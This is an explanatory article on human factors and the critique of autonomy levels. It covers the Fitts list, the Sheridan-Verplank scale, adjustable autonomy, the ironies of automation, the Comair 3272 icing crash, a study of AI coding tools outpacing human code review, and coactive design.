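# Automation as a Team Player: Coactive Design and the Critique of Autonomy Levels

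## Autonomy levels and adjustable autonomy

An autonomy level is a step on a scale of how much a machine does without a person, from the person doing the whole job to the machine doing it alone. Many writers call it a "level of automation". Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) drew up the best-known scale in 1978 for undersea robots. Engineers have since applied the idea to aircraft, cars and military robots, and they often choose a level early when designing a system.

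The critique of this practice comes largely from cognitive-systems engineering, a field that treats the people and machines doing a job as one system and studies how that system notices things, decides and acts. Its leading critics of autonomy levels include David Woods, who helped found the field, and Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions at work. Jeffrey Bradshaw and Matthew Johnson, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, developed the critique into a design method.

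### Function allocation and the Fitts list

The original aim of automation was to replace people with machines wherever a machine could do the task better, faster or more cheaply. During and after the Second World War, researchers in human factors (the study of how equipment and work fit the people involved) tried to give this aim a rational basis. They compared the general strengths of people and machines to decide which should perform each of a system's functions, a process called function allocation.

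Its founding document is Fitts (1951), *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system*, a report on air traffic control that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited for the US National Research Council. Ten researchers wrote the report, but the short list it is remembered for carries only Fitts's name. According to the Fitts list, humans are better at detecting very faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from a large long-term memory, reasoning inductively and exercising judgment. Machines are better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, computing, doing many things at once, and holding information briefly before erasing it completely. Engineers nicknamed the approach MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

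Read literally, the list implies that a designer should automate every function on the machine's side and leave the rest to the operator. In an air traffic control centre, a computer would then work out arrival times, while a controller would judge whether a pilot had understood an instruction. But Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines might one day be able to do, which was wise, since some of the human entries now look dated. They also recognised that cost, training and the upkeep of people's skills matter in deciding what to automate.

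Under the literal rule, the designer assigns each function entirely to a person or a machine before anyone uses the system. The ten-level scale loosened this rule by describing ways for a person and a computer to share a single decision.

### The ten Sheridan-Verplank levels

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) reviewed what was then known about controlling underwater vehicles from a distance. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors, and usually arms or thrusters, that a person operates remotely. There was a strong case for such machines because divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, many undersea jobs varied too much for fixed machinery, and nobody knew how to build robots that could do these jobs entirely alone.

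Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank therefore looked for something in between. One part of their answer was supervisory control, in which a person instructs a computer, the computer runs the machine by itself for a while, and the person watches and steps in when necessary. T. L. Brooks, a thesis student in the same MIT laboratory, was building such a system. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator moved a robot arm to the nut and recorded the position. The computer then closed the gripper, rotated it half a turn and pulled. Strong resistance meant the nut was still on the bolt, so the program repeated the cycle. If the resistance was low, the program ended and returned control to the operator. The operator could also interrupt at any time by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button.

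The other part of the answer was the scale of levels, which set out the options between manual work and full automation. The original table ran to three pages, and most later writers use a condensed version, which Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reprint in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*. The left and middle columns below paraphrase that version, and the right column lists what each level leaves to the person.

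| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Takes every decision and every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Chooses among all of them and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Chooses among the few and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Follows or ignores the suggestion, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
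| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoes in time or lets the action go ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Has to ask in order to find out |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program so determines | May or may not find out |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the person | Nothing |

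Suppose an undersea vehicle has to close one of twenty valves. At level 3, the computer marks the two or three likeliest valves on a screen and the operator closes one of them. At level 5, it picks a valve and closes it if the operator presses a key. At level 6, it picks a valve and closes it after ten seconds unless the operator cancels, so an operator who is looking elsewhere has in effect agreed. From level 7 up, the computer always closes the valve, and the levels differ only in what the operator hears about it.

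The valve example is deliberately small because Sheridan and Verplank's title for the original table limited the scale to decisions about "a single elemental decisive step". Level 10 meant that a computer took one such step with no human involvement, not that a robot could carry out a whole dive or a mission with several people and machines at work.

Johnson and colleagues point out that the original also had separate columns for the person's functions and the computer's, with arrows showing which function triggered which. Six elements made up the behaviour at every level: requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the other party about it. At level 1, the person gets the options, selects one and starts the action. At the higher levels, the computer takes over these elements, and the person's part shrinks to requests and approvals. The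 condensed list keeps the order of the levels but omits the diagram. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone had expected.

The roboticist Holly Yanco rated robots by how much human intervention they needed. A robot under full remote control scored 100% intervention and 0% autonomy, and a museum-style tour guide robot scored the reverse. Michael Goodrich and Alan Schultz arranged robots by their style of interaction with people, from direct remote control to collaboration between peers. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues treat both scales as further rankings of machines by their independence, although Goodrich and Schultz had a different aim.

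### Levels for four kinds of function

A single number is a crude label for a system that does several things. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, responded by splitting the work into four kinds of function and giving each its own level:

- Information acquisition: sensing and gathering data.
- Information analysis: working out what the data mean, for example by predicting where an object will be in a minute's time.
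- Decision and action selection: choosing what to do.
- Action implementation: doing it.

Each function can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can have a high level on one function and a low level on another. A car with a collision warning gathers radar data and computes the time to impact without the driver's help, but the driver decides whether to brake and presses the pedal. Automatic emergency braking keeps the same levels of acquisition and analysis but raises the levels of decision and action. Both cars might be called "partly automated", but the four-function profile shows how they differ. The ten-step list fits decision selection most naturally because it describes alternatives, suggestions and vetoes, while a general continuum from manual to automatic suits the other functions better.

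Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens meant the model to give designers an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. A designer proposes a type and level of automation and first evaluates how it affects its users' performance. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of wrong decisions or actions would be. If the design fails at either step, the designer tries a different level. For selecting an action, a low level could well be the right choice even where the technology would permit a high one, if the automation makes mistakes and they have serious consequences.

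In presenting their model, Parasuraman and colleagues already accept a good deal of what its critics would later argue. They state that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and that it can burden the operator with new demands for coordination. Sheridan and Verplank had made a similar point in 1978, predicting that better computer control would replace some human functions, put more weight on others, and so increase the need for good interaction between people and computers. These researchers and their critics disagree about whether a scale of levels helps to meet that need.

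### Adjustable autonomy

A designer using either scale still fixes the levels in advance. This works poorly when conditions vary, since a robot that steers well in an empty corridor may fail on a staircase, and an operator who has spare time now may have none an hour later. Adjustable autonomy means changing which functions a machine performs, and how independently it performs them, while the system is running. The computer scientist Gregory Dorais and his colleagues defined it as a capacity to operate with "dynamically varying levels of independence, intelligence and control". Other research groups use the terms sliding autonomy or adaptive automation, and Johnson and colleagues treat all three terms as one idea.

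A designer then has to answer two questions, one of which is what to adjust. The adjustment may cover only some functions. A search robot, for example, might hand over its steering at the foot of a staircase but keep mapping the building by itself. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* that machines could not take over work that needed sophisticated judgment, and people could not take over work that needed extremely precise movement. Adjustment made sense where their abilities overlapped, and for that work researchers proposed software that would give a task to whichever party was available.

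The designer also has to decide what triggers an adjustment and who or what has the authority to make it. The trigger might be a failure, a change of place or a rise in the operator's workload. Authority can rest with the person, the computer, or both, with each able to suggest a change for the other to approve. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* combines the question of authority with the four-function model, since a system may adapt its information acquisition without changing its action implementation. Earlier experiments had found that the type of function and the holder of the authority each affect task performance, workload and the operator's awareness of the situation, which is a reason for designers to consider both carefully.

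Mixed-initiative interaction, a related line of research, lets either party start or take over part of a task as the work unfolds. In James Allen's version, the system reasons about which party should take the initiative. The roboticist Robin Murphy and her co-workers used the label more narrowly, for software that draws a person's attention to a failed robot so that the person can take over its task. Mixed-initiative researchers stopped assuming that the designer assigns roles permanently, and they often had people and machines work in parallel. But they still tended to ask who should hold a task, and who had the authority to act, at a given moment.

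### Two senses of autonomy

So far "autonomy" has referred to two different properties, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to do a task without outside help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. Ordinary language also mixes the two. French speakers call a person who can live without assistance *autonome*, while an autonomous region governs itself, whether or not it is self-sufficient.

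Johnson and colleagues illustrate self-sufficiency with the Roomba, a household robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a room unaided. Its owner may still decide when it runs and which rooms are off limits, which would make it less self-directed but no worse at cleaning. Their example for self-directedness is the Mars rover, which had very little of it because NASA's engineers controlled it tightly. The early rovers could do more by themselves than NASA allowed. A mistake on Mars would have been extremely expensive, and according to Bradshaw and colleagues, NASA did not fully trust the rovers' more advanced abilities and had a sizeable team of engineers manage them in detail.

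A machine's competence and its freedom to act can be mismatched in either direction. Bradshaw and colleagues call it under-reliance when people hold back a machine that is competent for the situation, as NASA did, and over-trust when they give a machine more freedom than its abilities warrant. A machine low in both is a burden to its operators. Bradshaw and colleagues argue that even a machine high in both can cause trouble, because the people around it may not understand what it is doing.

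This distinction also separates the approaches described above. Function allocation and supervisory control concentrate on self-sufficiency, because the designer works out what the job requires and gives the machine the ability to do it. Adjustable autonomy concentrates on self-directedness, because the machine's abilities stay much the same while its permission to use them varies. Drone engineers worked first on self-sufficiency, making the aircraft fly stably and follow waypoints. Once it could do so reliably, the pressing question became one of self-directedness, or how much they were willing to let it do unsupervised.

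Woods, Klein, Bradshaw and Johnson argue that when people and machines work together, designers should manage how the two depend on each other and make sure each can observe, predict and direct the other. They think that choosing a machine's level of autonomy, or adjusting it as conditions change, is the wrong way to frame the design of such systems.

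## How automating a task changes the work around it

If designers take the Fitts list literally, they move a task from the person to the machine and expect the rest of the work to stay the same. Critics of autonomy levels call this expectation the substitution myth.

Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver no longer has to work the pedals on a motorway, but has to choose a speed and a gap, check that the system is tracking the right vehicle, work out why the car has just slowed down, and brake if the system misses something. Much of this is supervising the system, which a driver without cruise control doesn't have to do.

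According to Bradshaw and colleagues, automating a subtask makes the person and the machine interdependent, because they now share an activity and have to coordinate. The person sets goals for the machine, monitors it and steps in when it goes wrong, which takes different skills from doing the task by hand. Designers easily miss this change because an outsider watching someone use a good tool sees the same task done faster or better.

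### What automation leaves to the operator

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes how automation affects the people who run industrial plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable and inefficient try to remove them, but designers' own mistakes can be a major source of operating problems. Operators also still have to do every task that designers cannot work out how to automate, which leaves them with an arbitrary collection of tasks and sometimes little support for doing them.

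The main tasks left to the operator are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over is hard for someone who has only been watching. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed actions, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use.

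The operator also needs a current picture of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build one up, but a sudden failure leaves no time for that. A failure is also likely to require unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite lacking practice.

People also have trouble monitoring automated systems. Vigilance studies found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If engineers installed a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check each decision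 as the computer makes it and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies and gives no figures for how often takeovers fail. She cites one direct test, in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

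### Norman on missing feedback

Bainbridge also noticed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by counteracting each small change until it no longer can. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made this central to his explanation of accidents. He blamed them on a lack of feedback, the information that keeps people up to date with what a machine is doing, and disagreed with those who blamed too much automation.

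In 1985, the outer right engine of a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had too little time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled over and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, an aircraft with a three-person crew was losing fuel from one wing at 35,000 feet while the autopilot turned the control wheel to keep it level. The captain saw that the wheel was off centre only after the flight engineer noticed an odd fuel reading and mentioned it.

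Both autopilots moved the pilots' controls, so evidence of the problem was in the cockpit, but nothing drew anyone's attention to it. Norman later took part in an informal re-run of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The flight engineer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident.

Norman then imagined the captain handing control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. For the captain, the flying is automated either way. But a first officer who had to correct more and more would probably say so, and the crew would start looking for the reason. He also described a case without automation, the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated. The first officer did not realise, because this captain hardly ever answered him.

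Norman's thought experiment is plausible, but it provides no measurements, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build a general remedy. Programming an autopilot to report unusual wheel corrections would be easy, but detecting unforeseen faults and reporting them without nagging was hard. Designers had little reason to try, since an automatic device does its own job well without reporting what it is doing.

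Norman concluded that the automation of his day was at an awkward intermediate stage, able to take over routine work but not to handle every abnormality, and that designers should make it either more capable or less. He later applied the point to automated cars that need a driver ready to take over, recalling his argument that automation was most dangerous when "mostly there". Better feedback would help Bainbridge's operators keep an up-to-date picture of the plant, but it would not restore skills that had faded from lack of practice, so the two diagnoses call for partly different remedies.

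### Comair Flight 3272

On 9 January 1997, Comair Flight 3272, an Embraer EMB-120 turboprop, was approaching Detroit in cloud with its autopilot on. It crashed near Monroe, Michigan, killing all 29 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Icing Encounter and Uncontrolled Collision with Terrain* (1998) uses the flight recorders to reconstruct the final minute almost second by second.

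Thin, rough ice had formed on the wings, reducing lift and adding drag. The pilots had not turned on the de-icing boots, rubber strips along the front of the wing that inflate to crack off ice. *Comair Findings*, published by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), reprints the NTSB's explanation that leaving the boots off was consistent with the airline's procedures and that the pilots probably did not perceive that significant ice was building up.

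| Time | Aircraft and autopilot | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 15:53:59 | The aircraft is levelling off at 4,000 feet at about 166 knots, with its flaps retracted | A controller tells the pilots to turn left, and they select the new heading on the autopilot |
| 15:54:08 | The autopilot switches to holding altitude while the speed falls | The pilots are slowing to the 150 knots that the controller assigned |
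| 15:54:10 | At 156 knots the left bank reaches about 23 degrees, and the autopilot starts turning the control wheel right to counter the roll | The wheel moves right while the aircraft banks further left |
| 15:54:16 | The speed is below 150 knots and the bank is still steepening | The pilots have begun to add power |
| 15:54:21 | The speed is 147 knots | The captain points out the low-speed indicator |
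| 15:54:24 | At 146 knots and more than 45 degrees of bank, the autopilot disconnects | The autopilot warning sounds, and the stall warning starts at about the same time |
| 15:54:26 | The bank reaches about 140 degrees and the nose is 17 degrees below level | Both pilots exclaim |
| 15:54:29 | The nose is almost 50 degrees below level | The "bank angle" warning sounds |
| 15:54:40 | The recording ends | |

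The autopilot counteracted a worsening roll for fourteen seconds and then disconnected. The pilots got back an aircraft that was steeply banked and close to a stall, and the control input that had been opposing the roll was gone. The right engine was also producing more power than the left, which pushed the aircraft further into the roll.

The pilots could have seen the wheel moving the wrong way for a left turn, and the captain did notice the low speed. But in cloud they probably had no horizon to check against, and the warnings came late. *Embraer EMB-120RT*, the FAA's account of the accident, explains that the stall warning did not account for ice, which makes a wing stall at a higher speed. The bank-angle warning sounded only five seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

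A pilot flying by hand would have had to turn the wheel further and further right during a left turn, and would probably have felt that something was wrong. The NTSB had already warned, after an ATR-72 crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, that an autopilot can make it harder for pilots to recognise the effects of ice. In November 1994 the FAA prohibited pilots of the ATR-42 and ATR-72 from using the autopilot in icing conditions.

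The autopilot took over the handling of the aircraft, but Comair's pilots now had to know which of its modes were safe in which weather. After six icing incidents involving the EMB-120, a company memo in December 1995 restricted them to a single autopilot mode in icing conditions. That mode would start a descent if the aircraft could not maintain its speed. The memo also set a minimum speed of 160 knots. A company bulletin in October 1996 used different speeds and did not repeat that blanket minimum.

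The NTSB treated the use of the autopilot in icing as a safety issue but did not include it in the probable cause. It named the FAA's inadequate standards for flight in ice, de-icing procedures and minimum speeds as the probable cause. It listed the crew's decision to fly slowly with the flaps retracted, and Comair's unclear guidance on speed, as contributing factors.

The same report describes an earlier dispute about monitoring. In 1991, a Boeing 747 on autopilot rolled into a steep bank before its pilots noticed. The NTSB asked the FAA to require bank-angle warnings on 747s. The FAA declined, partly because such incidents were rarer than its design goal of one per 100,000 flight hours. That goal depended on pilots monitoring their instruments and catching the rare upset. The rarity of upsets was a fair reason to expect few accidents, but it also made the pilots' task more like the one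 in the vigilance studies, where people did badly.

### Promised benefits and observed effects

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operators did not expect and cannot readily explain. Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings used the term as the title of a 1997 handbook chapter. Bradshaw and colleagues cite that chapter for a table contrasting the promised benefits of automation with what happens in practice. The table's main rows are paraphrased here.

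| Promised benefit | Observed effect |
|---|---|
| The machine replaces human activity and performance improves | People's roles and working practices change, and familiar habits disappear |
| The machine frees people from work | People get new kinds of mental work, often at the wrong times |
| The machine directs attention to the right answer | People have more to keep track of and find it harder to stay aware of everything |
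| People need less knowledge | People need new knowledge and skills, and may lack the context to make decisions |
| People need the same feedback as before | People need new kinds of feedback for their new roles |
| The system becomes more flexible | More features and modes bring new kinds of error and new routes to failure |
| Human error falls | Coordination between people and machines breaks down in new ways, and machines can obscure information that people need |

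Bradshaw and colleagues call the right-hand column empirical, but it doesn't show how often the effects occur or how large they are. A designer can use it as a list of side effects to check for, but not to decide whether a particular system is worth having. Norman credited automation with better fuel efficiency and more punctual flights, and noted that accident rates had fallen as it spread.

The problems automation creates may also be hard to see because people work around them. Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue in *How to make automated systems team players* that many systems perform adequately only because their operators are resourceful enough to cope with uncommunicative machines. When the operators fail to cope, investigators blame human error. Christoffersen and Woods propose automation whose activity people can see and redirect.

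Bradshaw and colleagues also explain why more efficient tools do not necessarily reduce workload. Under what Woods and Erik Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, every system operates at its capacity, so people use any improvement to work faster or more intensively. For example, if new software halves the time an analyst needs for a report, a manager may ask for two reports.

The US Navy began its "Human Systems Integration" programme believing that more autonomous machines would let it run large ships with smaller crews. Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues warn against this kind of expectation in *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (2018), because operators of automated systems take on monitoring and coordination and need to be highly trained.

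### AI coding tools at one company

Software development offers a more recent test, with detailed records. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a target for engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the shared version.

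Hao He and his co-workers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of how much each developer used AI tools. They compared each developer's monthly output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months. This comparison accounts for lasting differences between developers and for events that affected the whole company. But the developers chose when to start, so some may have changed their working habits at the same time for other reasons.

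Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues' main estimate of the gain associated with AI use is smaller, at 1.46-fold. Two methods that compared adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted gave smaller, statistically weak average effects, though He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

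The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

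The company got more output, but faster coding made human review the bottleneck, and the company kept up by letting much of the code skip it. Total volume had tripled, so the percentages imply that people commented on roughly two-thirds more pull requests than before, but on a much smaller share of the code. The pattern also fits the law of stretched systems, though a manager had set the higher target openly. The average developer's active days rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%.

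The review figures have no comparison group, so they cannot separate the effect of AI-written code from that of management's decision to automate reviews. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. A defender of substitution could reply that much of the lost human review was dispensable. Settling that would require data on defects, serious incidents and the difficulty of maintaining the code later, which He and colleagues acknowledge their measures miss. They also did not measure how long developers spent checking the AI's code before submitting it, which would be the closest equivalent to Bainbridge's monitoring.

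### Where fewer people can be the right aim

Bradshaw and colleagues accept that there is a good case for minimising human involvement in some work, such as certain jobs in industrial manufacturing. Bainbridge's analysis suggests one reason. If a process is easy and cheap to shut down, the system can stop itself, unlike an aircraft in flight, and nobody has to take over while it is running.

She also thought failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, because no operator could react in time. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Bradshaw and colleagues note that nearly all of the most challenging deployments of their time, including military drones, NASA's rovers and disaster-inspection robots, depended on human experts. They thought the experts were there partly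 to make up for the machines' limitations, but also because the missions required people and machines to work together.

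## Arguments against autonomy levels, and the replies

In 2011, Johnson and colleagues argued that an autonomy level leaves out most of what matters when a person and a machine have to work together. They raised six objections: levels mix different kinds of function, have no consistent order, omit the context of the work, encourage oversimplification, exclude teamwork, and give designers little guidance. They concluded that levels were "incomplete and insufficient" as a model for designing complex human-machine teams.

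The fullest replies appeared in 2018, in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. David Kaber, an engineer then at North Carolina State University, wrote the lead article. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he listed several criticisms of levels, including that designers should never use some levels and that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber still wanted to keep levels and to describe in more detail how people respond to each one. Sheridan, Wickens, Johnson and others wrote commentaries on his article, and many of their arguments also bear on the six objections in the 2011 article.

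### A worked example at level 6

Johnson and colleagues illustrated their case with a single level that combined all the scale's basic elements. They took level 6 from Sheridan and Verplank's original table, at which the computer selects an action and warns the person in time to stop it, and added a feature of level 8, at which the computer reports what it has done only if the person asks. They considered this a fair use of the table because a footnote there mentioned other possible variations.

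| Step | What the person does | What the computer does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests options | Gets the options |
| 2 | Requests a selection | Selects an action |
| 3 | Approves the action | Starts the action |
| 4 | Requests a report, if wanted | Tells the person what it did |

In one example, an undersea vehicle has to close one of twenty valves. The operator asks which valves would stop a leak, and the computer lists them. The operator asks it to choose, and it picks valve 12 and tells the operator. Once the operator approves, the computer closes the valve, and it confirms the closure if asked.

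The operator's first three actions are hard constraints because the computer cannot take its next step without them. The request for a report is an example of soft interdependence. The valve closes whether or not the operator asks for the report, but the report may help the operator decide what to do next.

### Mixed functions

Level 6 combines task work with a simple form of teamwork. Getting options, selecting an action and starting it are task work, which one party could do alone. Requesting, approving and telling are teamwork because they involve both parties. The task work also mixes reasoning, deciding and acting. Johnson and colleagues object that a single number covers all of this, and so encourages the substitution myth.

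They direct this objection at both the original table and the condensed list, but it is much stronger against the list, which mostly describes what the computer does. The original table at least has separate columns showing who performs each element.

The four-function model of Parasuraman and colleagues is a partial reply to the objection that autonomy levels confuse reasoning, decisions and actions, since it gives analysis, decision and action separate levels. Johnson and colleagues answer that the model separates the functions but doesn't describe how the parties performing them depend on each other. For example, two cars could have identical profiles even if only one shows the driver which vehicle it is tracking. The driver of the other car would find it much harder to notice that the system had picked the wrong vehicle.

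### Whether the levels are in order

Authors who reprint the condensed list often label level 1 "low" and level 10 "high", which implies that the machine gains autonomy with each step up. Johnson and colleagues doubt this. If a computer filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they are, it may hold more power than a computer that selects one, even though getting the options seems a lesser job.

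Suppose one computer shows the operator four of the twenty valves and lets the operator choose, which puts it at level 3. A second computer shows all twenty and suggests valve 12, which the operator can ignore, so it is at level 4. The first operator cannot choose any of the sixteen missing valves and may not know they are missing, while the second can choose any valve. The level 3 computer therefore has more control over the outcome than the level 4 computer. The condensed list ranks what the computer offers, but it doesn't specify what else the operator can see.

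Johnson and colleagues also ask whether starting an action is worth more than telling someone about it. They think the answer probably depends on how critical the action is and how important the information is. Closing a valve that the operator can easily reopen may matter less than reporting that the pipe behind it has burst.

A further problem is that one number cannot express both senses of autonomy. A machine at level 6 out of 10 sounds semi-autonomous. The machine in the worked example is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it does all the task work. Johnson and colleagues say it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because it does nothing until the person asks. That judgment assumes the computer needs the person's approval to act. In the condensed version of level 6, the computer acts unless the person stops it, so it has some freedom, but the level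 still cannot express both properties.

In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues charted this distinction, with self-sufficiency on one axis and self-directedness on the other, and named the problems designers can expect in each corner.

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| High self-directedness | Over-trust | Poorly understood |
| Low self-directedness | Burden | Under-reliance |

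Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to move up the diagonal from the "burden" corner, giving the machine more freedom only as it becomes more capable. If the machine isn't capable enough for the circumstances, a person can take control or an automated policy can block harmful actions.

Machines that score high on both axes can still be a problem, because neither axis measures whether people can tell what the machine is doing. Woods calls such machines "strong silent automation", but the label does not fit all of them. Bradshaw and colleagues mention that a thermostat is self-sufficient and self-directed within its small task, and few people find one confusing. The label is probably better read as a warning about complex machines than as a description of every machine that scores high on both axes.

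Airlines ran into the problem of order in practice. In their reply to Kaber, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the FAA on how pilots use flight-path automation. Several airlines' policies had at first ranked the automation in a strict hierarchy of levels, but with experience the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. A pilot might steer by hand while the automatic throttle holds the speed, or let the autopilot steer and work the throttle by hand, and neither combination is clearly the higher level. The airlines rewrote their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

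Wickens defends a more flexible ordering, the degree of automation. A design has a higher degree if it automates a function more fully, or if it also automates a later function such as carrying out an action. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others would answer some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design.

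In a stage-by-stage comparison, one design clearly ranks above another if it automates at least as much at every stage and more at one of them. Automatic emergency braking therefore ranks above a collision warning. The two ways of flying have no clear ranking, because each automates something that the other leaves to the pilot.

The objection about order therefore holds against both the original table and the condensed list whenever someone uses the numbers to rank whole machines. A designer can still order machines by how completely they automate one function, or by how long they can run without help. The chart itself has two ordered axes, so it is an argument against a single scale rather than against ordering.

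### Context and the size of the task

Whether a machine counts as autonomous also depends on how people define its task, and almost any machine qualifies if the task is narrow enough. Johnson and colleagues give the example of the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency in which driverless cars had to navigate a course. The successful cars were fully autonomous at that task but could not have gone to a shop and fetched groceries. Some unsuccessful cars could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. They might seem semi-autonomous, but they would be fully autonomous if the task were redefined as following an empty road.

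Bradshaw and colleagues make the same point about people. A US Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous, but he depends on his team, which depends on other units and on the wider mission. They conclude that autonomy describes how a machine, its work and the situation fit together, and they reject treating it as "a widget" that an engineer can install.

This objection largely does not apply to the original table, because its title limited the task to a single step. It applies much more strongly to people who used the condensed list without the title and gave one number to a vehicle or a mission.

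Mica Endsley, who studies how operators keep track of a changing situation, offers a version of levels that includes the missing context. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she has the designer ask which function to automate, at what level and when. A level then applies to a particular function under certain conditions, and it can change as the conditions do. An ordered scale can meet the objection if its users state the function and the conditions.

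One part of the objection does apply to Sheridan and Verplank's original table, in which only the person can request options and only the computer can tell the other party what it did. The person therefore starts the activity and has an implied duty to monitor it. The table does not describe a robot that notices a gas leak and asks its operator to look at it, or an operator who tells the robot something it could not have sensed.

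A level also describes an arrangement that already exists. Neelam Naikar made this point in the special issue, as Kaber (2019) summarises in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*. A level specifies who does what, but a designer preparing for changing conditions also needs to know who *can* do what. If the valve operator's display fails, the crew cannot tell from the fact that the system normally runs at level 3 whether the computer could pick a valve by itself or a second operator could reach the valve by hand.

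### Oversimplified thinking

Johnson and colleagues also object that levels lead people to see work as a sequence of separate steps when much of it happens at once. The diagram of level 6 shows a sequence from request to report. But the computer has to inform the person "in plenty of time to stop it", so the person must follow and judge the computer's work as it proceeds. The level also seems to need a stop function, which the diagram lacks. They suggest that simplifying the work into a sequence may explain the omission.

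The scale's lack of a stop function is weak evidence that autonomy levels cause designers to oversimplify, because Sheridan and Verplank could have added one without giving up the scale. Their own laboratory had considered interruption, since the operator of Brooks's nut-removing arm could halt it at any time. Johnson and colleagues did not compare designers who used levels with designers who did not, so the claim remains plausible but untested.

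Christopher Miller (2017) made a more general argument in the special issue that relationships between people and automation vary continuously and along many dimensions, so any set of levels cuts them into blocks and treats everything within a block as alike. His counterexample is a common e-mail filter, which might delete some messages unseen, move others to a junk folder where the user can check them, and learn from the user's corrections. A single level for the whole filter would misrepresent it, and Miller thinks separate levels for each stage of its information processing would too.

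Miller's argument applies to the original table, the condensed list and the four-function model, but it doesn't rule out levels for good. He accepts that dividing a continuous range into categories is useful when it removes detail that hides the underlying causes. But he thinks researchers don't yet know enough about human-automation interaction to tell which details they can safely remove. He agrees with Kaber that the field needs better models, but thinks it needs them before it can develop a good set of levels.

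### What levels omit about teamwork

Much of what makes someone a good colleague is not strictly necessary for the job. Johnson and colleagues give everyday examples, such as mentioning that you are running late, warning someone to watch their step, or offering to collect a prescription while passing the chemist. From their observations, they suggest that this kind of support separates great teams from good ones, although they give no measurements.

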